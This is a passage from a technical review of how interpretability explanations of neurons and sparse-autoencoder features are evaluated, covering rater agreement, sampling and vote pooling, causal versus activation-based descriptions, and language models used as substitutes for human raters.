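The kappa of −0.04 reflects a gap in the evidence, although researchers sometimes dismiss it as an accident of the formula. Each rater rejected two concepts, and they never rejected the same one, so the ratings are no evidence that any particular concept is worse than the others. The raters may be competent and have had nothing bad to reject. Mixing in concepts that don't belong to the inputs would show whether the raters can recognise bad concepts. It would also help to interpret results such as LACOAT's kappa of 0.35 on a question where nearly every majority answer was yes.

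Raters can have a high kappa even if they are all judging the wrong thing. If several people judged "zebra, because of stripes" by looking for stripes, their kappa could be 1 even for the imaginary network that relies on grass.

Agreement also depends on what counts as the same answer. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, had five people sort highlighted regions of bird photographs into groups and name each group. For pictures of the Laysan albatross, two annotators both grouped, on average, 82% of the regions that at least one of them had grouped. Their groups could be matched one to one for 74% of the shared regions. The names were less consistent. One annotator's "Eye" corresponded to groups that another had called "Head", "Eye" and "Head and Wing". The researchers had first removed groups of fewer than three images because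 the instructions ruled them out. These groups were probably among the most idiosyncratic, so removing them may have raised the agreement.

### Which pictures raters see

Researchers most often test an explanation of a single neuron (one of the numbers in a layer's activations) by showing people the inputs that activate it most and asking whether the explanation fits. Yang and colleagues' groundability and Kůr and colleagues' question about channels both work this way. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, prove that this test measures recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that show the concept, but not precision, the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the neuron strongly.

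One example is a neuron that responds to pets. The test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. The table adds two pictures of empty rooms, because a correlation is undefined for a concept that appears in every picture.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
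| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Raters who see only the three active pictures will approve of "animal" as readily as "pet", since all three show animals. They would have to see the bear to notice the mistake. Precision has the opposite fault of giving perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, and only the correlation singles out "pet".

The researchers turned this into two tests of 18 measures for scoring an explanation. They started with the correct concept for a neuron and either deleted half of its labels at random, making the concept too narrow, or doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, making it too broad. If a measure is sound, its score should fall both times. On real neurons, recall fell in 98.7% of cases when labels were deleted and in none when they were added. Five measures passed both tests. One of them, correlation, was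 also the best at telling right from wrong explanations for neurons with a known function, such as final-layer neurons that each represent one class.

Adding some random pictures to the strongest ones, a common compromise, didn't make the correlation reliable. Even then, extra labels lowered it in only 60% of cases, because most concepts are rare. If the extra labels fall on one picture in a thousand, a random sample of 25 has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them.

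### Estimating the correlation from a few pictures

In their crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues therefore set out to measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over a whole collection of photographs:

ρ = average of ā(x) · c̄(x)

For each photograph x, ā(x) is how far the neuron's activation lies from its average, in standard deviations, and c̄(x) is the same for the concept's presence. The network supplies the activations, but people have to judge whether the concept is present. With 50,000 photographs, three raters per photograph and $0.004 per answer, evaluating one explanation of one neuron would cost $600.

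A small random sample takes less work but is usually useless. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs show a ground beetle, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing no beetles.

Importance sampling solves this by drawing informative photographs more often and then correcting for it. Ideally, each photograph's chance of being drawn would be proportional to the size of its contribution to the correlation, |ā(x) · c̄(x)|. But c̄ is unknown until the raters answer, so the researchers used estimates from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They weighted each answer by p/q, where p is the photograph's chance of selection in a random draw and q is its actual chance. A photograph drawn 50 times as often as in a random sample counts one fiftieth as much. In simulations and a small trial with real workers, this method was about as accurate as random sampling while using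 one thirtieth as many photographs.

The weighting keeps SigLIP's mistakes from biasing the estimate, but they can still make it noisier. If SigLIP misses beetles in dim light, such photographs rarely enter the sample, and each one that does gets a large weight. The researchers also tried sampling by activation alone, without any image-text model. This took more photographs than SigLIP-guided sampling but still far fewer than random sampling, so researchers can leave an image-text model out of the sampling if they use moderately more photographs.

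### Pooling unreliable votes

To find out how often workers were wrong, the researchers chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine workers label each of 300 photographs. About 13% of the answers were wrong when checked against the labels that came with the photographs. This is a serious problem for rare concepts, because false yes answers can far outnumber correct ones. If there were 50 beetles among 50,000 photographs, one vote on each photograph would yield about 44 correct yes answers and about 6,500 false ones.

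A majority vote treats two yes votes out of two as certainty. Bayesian pooling instead calculates how probable it is that the concept is present, given the votes, the error rate and a prior, which is the probability before anyone has voted. With a prior of 0.01 and two yes votes, the result is

0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

If two people say that a photograph contains a beetle, it probably still doesn't, because beetles are so rare in the photographs that both people are more likely to be wrong than right. A third yes vote raises the probability that there is a beetle to about 0.75.

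The researchers tried two kinds of prior: 0.01 for every photograph, and SigLIP's own estimate, limited to between 0.001 and 0.999. The table shows how much this choice can matter.

| Votes | Prior of 0.01 | SigLIP estimate of 0.5 | SigLIP estimate of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two no | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| One yes, one no | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| Two yes | 0.31 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |
| Three yes | 0.75 | 0.997 | over 0.999 |

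When SigLIP's confidence is very high, two workers who both disagree with its prediction barely change the final answer. This is reasonable if SigLIP is right far more often than the workers, but the answer is then hardly a human judgement.

Pooling with estimates from SigLIP, an image-text model, reached the same accuracy as the other methods with about a fifth of the votes. Pooling with the fixed prior did about as well as a plain majority vote, so nearly all of the reduction in votes came from SigLIP's estimates rather than from Bayes' rule.

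The formula also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If most people mistake a certain kind of weevil for a ground beetle, three yes votes are closer to one vote than to three independent ones, and 0.75 is too high.

### What 180,000 judgements showed

The main study covered two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. The researchers picked 100 neurons from each and collected explanations from five methods, giving 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. Two workers judged 90 photographs per pair, at a total cost of $720.

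Linear Explanations chooses the concept whose presence best predicts a neuron's activation over its whole range. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match neurons to concepts, and INVERT selects from the dataset's own class names. DnD and MAIA both use language models to describe the images that activate a neuron most, and MAIA also runs small experiments. The table gives the average correlations for ResNet-50, with each method's rank in brackets. For the automatic score, SigLIP replaced the workers.

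| Method | Automatic score | Votes pooled with SigLIP's prior | Votes pooled without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 (1) | 0.211 (1) | 0.178 (1) |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 (2) | 0.182 (2) | 0.150 (3) |
| INVERT | 0.187 (3) | 0.164 (4) | 0.126 (4) |
| DnD | 0.153 (4) | 0.166 (3) | 0.158 (2) |
| MAIA | 0.140 (5) | 0.131 (5) | 0.122 (5) |

Oikarinen and colleagues write that "the order between methods remained stable" between the automatic and the human evaluation, and take this as a sign that the automatic one is reliable. For ViT-B-16 the two orders are identical, whether or not SigLIP's prior is used in pooling the human votes. For ResNet-50, DnD ranks fourth in the automatic evaluation, but third in the human evaluation with the prior and second without it. DnD's lead over CLIP-Dissect is well within the margin of error, but its lead over INVERT, which the automatic score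 ranks above DnD, is about twice the standard error of the difference.

The comparison is also not fully independent of SigLIP, which produced the automatic scores, determined which photographs the workers saw and, in one version, supplied the prior. SigLIP also supplied the labels from which Linear Explanations, the winning method, learned its explanations. The researchers used the automatic score to select the five methods, so a method that people would rate highly but SigLIP scored poorly could not have entered the study. The best evidence for Linear Explanations is that it also came first when the votes were pooled without SigLIP's prior.

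None of the methods did well in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.2 means the concept's presence accounts for about 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Wrong votes lower the human scores somewhat, but the automatic scores are not much higher.

#### The revised study

The researchers later repeated the work on a larger scale for *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026). With ten test neurons instead of five, the workers' error rate was about 23%, not 13%. At that rate, three yes votes would give a probability of only 0.27 with the old prior of 0.01, and 0.66 with the revised study's prior of 0.05. The estimated savings are also smaller, about 13-fold from the sampling and 3-fold from the pooling. The new main study used three workers and 180 photographs per pair and cost $2,160.

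Its supplement also reports agreement, using a version of kappa for more than two raters. In the main study, kappa was low, at 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. Some of the disagreement came from the explanations, since MAIA occasionally produced phrases such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't look for in a photograph. But even on the test neurons with clear concepts, the workers reached only 0.40 while three of the researchers reached 0.77, so careful raters can evidently do this task much more consistently than low-paid workers.

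Removing SigLIP's prior changed the rankings again. For ResNet-50, DnD is now third, practically level with CLIP-Dissect. For ViT-B-16, the bottom three methods are in the reverse of their automatic order. Linear Explanations still comes first for both networks, but its lead on ViT-B-16 depends heavily on the prior. It scores 0.245 against CLIP-Dissect's 0.157 with the prior and 0.102 against 0.093 without it, and the latter difference is not statistically significant.

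This could be people correcting SigLIP, but a test in the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* suggests it is more likely noise. For neurons with clear concepts, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human votes per explanation, and the main study had only 540. Those concepts were the names of common object classes, which image-text models recognise well, so people may have a larger advantage with more unusual descriptions. The votes are reliable enough to show that the explanations are poor on average and that Linear Explanations is probably the best of the five, but not to rank the other four.

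### What activates a neuron and what the neuron does

Even with perfect raters, the method used by Oikarinen and colleagues would not show whether a concept drives the model's outputs. They state that it evaluates explanations of the step from the input to the neuron's activation, and that the step from the activation to the output will require a different methodology.

In the network with two numbers, "stripes" would rightly get an excellent correlation as an explanation of h2, the activation that tracks striped texture. But h2 has no influence on the zebra score.

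A neuron may affect the output in a way that its inputs don't suggest. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active on words about cats and, when amplified, makes the model more likely to write words such as "cute" and "lovely". The paper's system writes and tests separate descriptions of what activates a feature and how the feature changes the output. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features for which both were reliable. Language models wrote the descriptions and did much of the scoring, so the exact figure depends on how finely they distinguish meanings, but even a much lower figure would make it unsafe to infer a feature's effect from its inputs.

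*SAEExplainer* (2026) presents a model trained to describe features. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B, its descriptions still scored above 80% on what activates a feature, but their scores on how the feature affects the output kept falling and were lowest in the deepest layer tested. The training rewarded descriptions only for predicting activations, which may explain part of the gap.

Scoring a description of an effect is not very hard. Liu and colleagues amplify a feature, record which words become more or less likely, and have a language model mark the words that the description covers. The score is the share of the total increase that the description captures, minus a penalty for words it wrongly implies became more likely. Suppose that amplifying a feature raises "cute" by 3 points, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. "Affectionate words" captures 5 of the 6 points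 of increase and scores 0.83. "Words that describe animals" also covers "fierce", so it loses a point and scores 0.67. People could do the marking just as well, without guessing at anything inside the model.

The same team had two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rate 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. They judged how well a third description connected what activates a feature with what it does. Their pass-or-fail verdicts matched those of the language-model judge for 95% and 92.5% of the features. The study is rare in having both human ratings and interventions for the same features, but it compares the ratings with the language model's verdicts on the description, not with the size of the interventions' effects.

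### What a test of effects would need

To find out whether people's approval of a concept predicts its effect on the output, researchers have to measure both for the same concepts. Suppose that half of the concepts in a study drive the output and half don't. If raters approve of 90% of those that do and 85% of those that don't, an approved concept has a 51% chance of driving the output, and the ratings are nearly useless. If they approve of 90% and 30% instead, the chance is 75%. Approval is equally common among the effective concepts in both cases, so a study that only includes effective concepts can't distinguish the two. A study that reports an average rating next to an average ablation effect, as Yu and colleagues' did, can't distinguish them either.

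The concepts also need to vary in plausibility. A good set would have equal numbers of plausible concepts that drive the output, plausible ones that don't (such as stripes in the network that uses grass), implausible ones that do, and implausible ones that don't. Raters who judged by plausibility alone would then be right half the time. Competent raters would also often answer "no", so kappa would be informative.

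The number of concepts matters more than the number of raters, since extra raters can't make a small set of concepts representative. A study needs roughly 200 concepts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing raters who are right about 60% of concepts from raters who are guessing. Most of the rating studies described above used far fewer concepts.

Raters should see inputs from the whole range of a concept's activation, and they should not know which method produced an explanation or what the intervention found. They should be asked a question that they have some way of answering from what is on the screen, such as what the model would do if the concept were removed. Including some items with known answers would let the researchers measure these raters' error rate on this task, which is safer than borrowing 13% or 23% from a study of photographs. If the researchers pool the votes, the prior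 should not come from a model that helped to write the explanations.

Finally, the interventions have to be reliable, because the human judgements are scored against them. Li and colleagues found that different measures of a concept's effect agreed only moderately, so one kind of intervention is not enough. A study could use both ablation and steering, compare each effect with that of a correlated concept the model is known to ignore, and count a concept as driving the output only if both tests show that it does. If the tests conflict, it is unclear whether the concept drives the output, so the preregistration should state that the study will exclude such concepts.

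## Whether language models can stand in for annotators

Testing 200 concepts with careful raters would stretch most research budgets but would cover only a tiny part of a current system. A sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 9B can have 131,000 features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated that a language model could describe a million features for $200. Oikarinen and colleagues paid crowd workers $2,160 to check 1,000 descriptions. At that rate, checking a million descriptions would cost over $2 million, although checking a description is different work from writing one.

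Besides costing less than human annotators, language models can answer each question in a fresh context, so earlier items don't influence later answers. Adding conditions costs almost nothing, so researchers can include controls that many human studies leave out, such as random concepts or no explanation. Much of the work is reading a few sentences and recognising what they have in common, which language models do well.

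However, these explanations are meant for people. A language model can process hundreds of concepts at once, can interpret obscure terms and may be able to do the classifier's task without any explanation, so its success is weak evidence that a person would succeed. It has also learned human assumptions from text, such as that stripes identify a zebra. If people approve of "zebra, because of stripes" for the imaginary network that relies on grass, a language model probably will too.

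A language model can therefore give the answers that people would give without correctly identifying what drives an output. Suppose people are right about 60 of 100 concepts, and a language model gives the same yes-or-no answer as they do for 90. The model must then be right about between 50 and 70 concepts and share at least 30 of the people's 40 errors.

### Simulated users in ConSim

Poché and colleagues replaced the participants in a forward simulation test with a language model. Their framework, ConSim, tests explanations of text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. It works in five steps.

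1. A factorisation method or a sparse autoencoder finds between 3 and 500 concepts in the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer.
2. Each concept appears as the five words that activate it most, plus the five that activate it least if its values can be negative. An alternative version uses labels written by another language model.
3. For each text, a concept's importance is the amount of the concept multiplied by the rate at which the class score rises with it. Averaging over the texts that the classifier puts in a class gives the concept's importance for that class.
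4. The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, receives the task, the class names and the important concepts for each class. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts that mattered for each text.
5. The simulator predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations. Its score is the share it predicts correctly.

The prompt shows each concept's importance with plus or minus signs instead of a number, because language models compare numbers unreliably. Poché and colleagues divide each concept's importance by the sum of the absolute importances of all concepts. A share of at least 0.3 appears as "++" and a smaller positive share as "+", with minus signs for concepts that count against a class. The prompt leaves out concepts with shares below 0.05.

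Half of the 40 texts are ones the classifier got wrong. As controls, some prompts contain no explanation, and others treat each individual activation as a concept. Some versions replace class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", so the simulator can't simply match a biography to a profession.

GPT-4o-mini completed about 24,000 prompts for roughly $7. If a person needed ten minutes for each, the same work would take about 4,000 hours.

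The table compares each method with no explanation in otherwise identical settings. A tie counts as half a win.

| Source of the concepts | Wins against no explanation | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 65% | +7.6 points |
| Sparse autoencoder | 57% | +3.9 points |
| Independent component analysis | 57% | +3.5 points |
| Individual activations | 53% | +2.1 points |
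| Principal component analysis | 47% | −1.8 points |
| Singular value decomposition | 44% | −2.8 points |

Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first overall, but it works only when activations are never negative. Poché and colleagues had to adapt two of the classifiers for it and could not use it on the other three.

Poché and colleagues did not test whether people would produce the same ranking. They cite earlier evidence that simulated and human users give similar results, but acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" for this ranking. Two Gemini models also ranked non-negative matrix factorisation first, so the result isn't specific to GPT-4o-mini.

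The ranking is also only loosely related to faithfulness. Its correlations with four measures of how well the concepts preserve the classifier's activations and outputs were between 0.28 and 0.46.

### Predictions that ignore the explanation

Explanations made almost no difference when the simulator saw the real class names. For the three best methods, adding each class's concepts to the 20 examples lowered accuracy by 0.3 points with real names and raised it by 5.8 points with anonymous ones. Poché and colleagues suspected that the simulator was classifying the texts itself.

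*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a follow-up with the same first author, broadly reproduced the ranking and investigated this suspicion. On several datasets, a simulator that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70%. Because half of the classifier's outputs in the test were wrong, always giving the correct class would score only 50%. A simulator that scores 70% must therefore match at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). Balancing right and wrong outputs doesn't fully prevent high scores from simulators that know nothing about the classifier, since they can make the same mistakes it does.

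Even poor concepts did little to lower the scores. In a task that involved telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method's main concept for "dentist" consisted of words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against the class. Another method's concept included "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both methods scored 71.2%. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when the simulator would have answered differently, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

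When class names are anonymized, a method's high rank may also partly reflect how well its concepts reveal those names. The follow-up added a baseline whose "concepts" are just the original class names, so the explanation for Class_0 is "surgeon". This baseline contains no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method. The simulator could use it to decode the labels and then classify the texts itself. A concept such as "surgery, scalpel" reveals the label in much the same way.

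People could exploit this leak too, so the test is at fault as much as the language model. The follow-up recommends including the leaky baseline, using more of the classifier's errors and choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve. Its simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger models might make better use of the explanations but also depend on them less.

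### Feedback from a language model during training

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* uses language models earlier, to shape the concepts during training. Its classifier, ECO-Concept, gives every word an attention weight between 0 and 1 for each concept. The sum of a concept's weights is the amount of that concept in the text, and the class scores depend only on these amounts.

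After ordinary training, GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a concept is especially strong and summarises what the highlighted words have in common. GPT-4o-mini then uses the summary to mark matching words in 100 texts. Further training reduces the squared difference between these marks and the concept's attention weights, giving more influence to important concepts:

penalty = importance × Σ (attention − mark)²

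Suppose a concept gives "lovely" a weight of 0.5 and "golden" a weight of 0.9, and its summary is "the colour of the beer". GPT-4o-mini marks "lovely" as 0 and "golden" as 1, so the squared differences between weights and marks are 0.25 and 0.01. Training therefore mainly reduces the attention to "lovely". If GPT-4o finds no common meaning, all the marks are 0 and training suppresses the concept. In the experiments, the meanings settled within three rounds.

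The feedback changes the classifier as well as its labels. But a concept named "colour" could still measure something else, because the classifier's representation of each word also reflects the rest of the text. Attention to "golden" might rise whenever a review is favourable, and neither GPT-4o-mini nor a person could see this from the highlighted words.

To check the language models' judgements, 42 people rated how much they agreed with the summaries, and 21 rated the highlighting. Average ratings for the seven datasets ranged from 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5. The study doesn't report how people rated deliberately wrong summaries, so some of this agreement may come from people accepting any reasonable suggestion.

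The 42 participants also did the first two of three tasks that compared ECO-Concept with other methods. In the first, they looked for an intruder, the one text out of four that did not share the others' concept. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Dataset | ECO-Concept | Cockatiel | ConceptSHAP | ProtoTEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 76.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
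| Beer reviews | 75.0% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 76.7% | 66.7% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Film reviews | 90.0% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| News articles | 90.0% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Twitter news | 86.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 73.3% |
| Scientific citations | 70.0% | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Each percentage appears to come from 60 answers, three for each of 20 concepts. If so, ECO-Concept leads on Twitter news by one answer, but it also comes first on all seven datasets, which is more convincing.

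In the second task, participants rated the concepts from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. ECO-Concept got the highest average on every scale for every dataset. Participants saw a language model's summary beside the examples, so they were partly rating the summary.

The third task was the forward simulation test, which used 24 other people and in which the explanations could give away the answer. ECO-Concept barely beat Cockatiel, with 98.3% correct predictions against 96.7% for beer reviews and 86.7% against 83.3% for news articles. Each condition had 60 answers, so ECO-Concept led by one answer on beer reviews and two on news articles.

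The three tasks suggest that ECO-Concept's concepts are easier to understand than those of the other methods, but they don't show that the feedback is responsible, because the study compared versions with and without it only on automatic measures. One of these measures, the share of concepts with a clear meaning, relies on a language model's summaries. Across the 28 combinations of method and dataset in the published tables, this share correlates only at about 0.5 with people's success at finding intruders.

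### How closely models match human raters

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) popularized this kind of automation. GPT-4 described what activated a neuron in GPT-2, then used the description to simulate the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations. The team also paid contractors to write and evaluate descriptions.

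OpenAI's announcement of the same name covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and reports that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. Bau Lab's course page *Automated Interpretability* reports an average score of only 0.147 in one layer and adds that larger simulators did better but had not reached human performance.

Later language models match people more closely on a simpler task. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave raters five short texts, four of which activated a sparse-autoencoder feature. People identified the one that didn't 65% of the time, whereas guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The task requires no written description of the feature, so a badly worded description can't make a clear feature look obscure.

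The table shows how closely scores from people and language models agreed in this study and two from 2026.

| Study | What raters did | Features | Correlation between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Found the intruder | 56 | 0.85 (ranks) |
| *C²R* | Used a description to predict which texts activate a feature | 30 | 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | Rated how well a description links a feature's inputs and effects | 40 | 0.81 and 0.78 (ranks, one for each person) |

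The 0.85 is close to the 0.87 correlation between two people on 40 features. But the human raters were the researchers, and those 40 features had only three to five questions each. On that smaller set, the model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had a correlation of 0.86 with one person and 0.69 with the other.

The five language models that Paulo and Belrose tested correlated with people at 0.64 to 0.84, while the four larger ones correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91. People answered far fewer questions per feature, so noise explains some of this difference. The rest may come from errors the models share, which averaging several models would not remove.

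A high rate of matching answers can also be misleading when comparing a model with people, as it is between people who nearly always answer "yes". In *C²R*, GPT-5-mini matched people on 97.3% of answers, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. One likely reason for the gap is that most texts don't activate a given feature, so the usual answer is "no".

Combining people's answers before comparing them with a model's can make the model look better than it is. Suppose three people and a language model are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. Two people will agree on 68% of items. The people's majority answer is right about 90% of the time, so the model will agree with it on 74%. Comparing 74% with 68% makes the model seem better than a person, although they are equally accurate.

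*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by giving people a similar advantage. It compares the model's agreement with people's combined answer to a held-out person's agreement with the median of the other people's scores. In its study of code summaries, GPT-4-turbo agreed significantly less than the held-out person did, even on the items where people agreed most. *RouterInterp* (2026) found no significant difference between human–human and human–model agreement on descriptions of how a language model routes text to its specialised parts, but the study was small and could have missed a moderate difference.

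*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a language model working from image captions described features and predicted their activations more accurately than human users did, though the comparison covers only two features. If the result holds more widely, high scores from such a model would show that a pattern exists, but people might not be able to recognise it.

### From what activates a feature to what it causes

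Most of this agreement concerns what activates a feature, and agreement is weaker when the question is closer to causation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had people and language models grade explanations of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Kappa between people and models was 0.75 for the quality of the descriptions but only 0.48 for whether the plan for validating an explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another about the plans.

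*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found a larger discrepancy between people and language models in a counterfactual simulation test. The explanations were a model's own accounts of its reasoning, not lists of concepts. Reading them raised the accuracy of 28 people from 61.4% to 63.4%. Among language models acting as judges, the average gain was about 15 points for the stronger model and 31 for the weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

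Some of the difference may come from the design. The judges' averages covered explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's. The judges could apparently decline to answer when they lacked information, which would lower their accuracy before they saw explanations and exaggerate the gain. Even so, a study that used only the judges would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people. Participants also overestimated how much the explanations helped them, as their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

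Even if a language model agreed perfectly with human annotators, that would not show that its judgments about causes were correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used interventions to test GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Researchers who want a language model to judge causes should check its answers against measured effects rather than human ratings.

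Paulo, Mallen and colleagues give the language model a more limited role. They let the explained model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with an intervention on a feature. A second language model then measures how much more likely the feature's description becomes after the altered text:

S = average log p(description | altered text) − average log p(description | normal text)

If the description is ten times as likely after the altered text, S is about 2.3. One feature made the model write words related to reputation, although the inputs that activated it had no simple description. A rater who saw only those inputs could easily have dismissed the feature as meaningless.

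The intervention supplies the causal evidence here. The annotating language model only has to identify the change in the text, and people could check its answers on a sample. However, a very strong intervention can make the model being studied write much the same thing whatever the prompt, so almost any feature would look easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only when the interventions change that model's output probabilities by the same amount.
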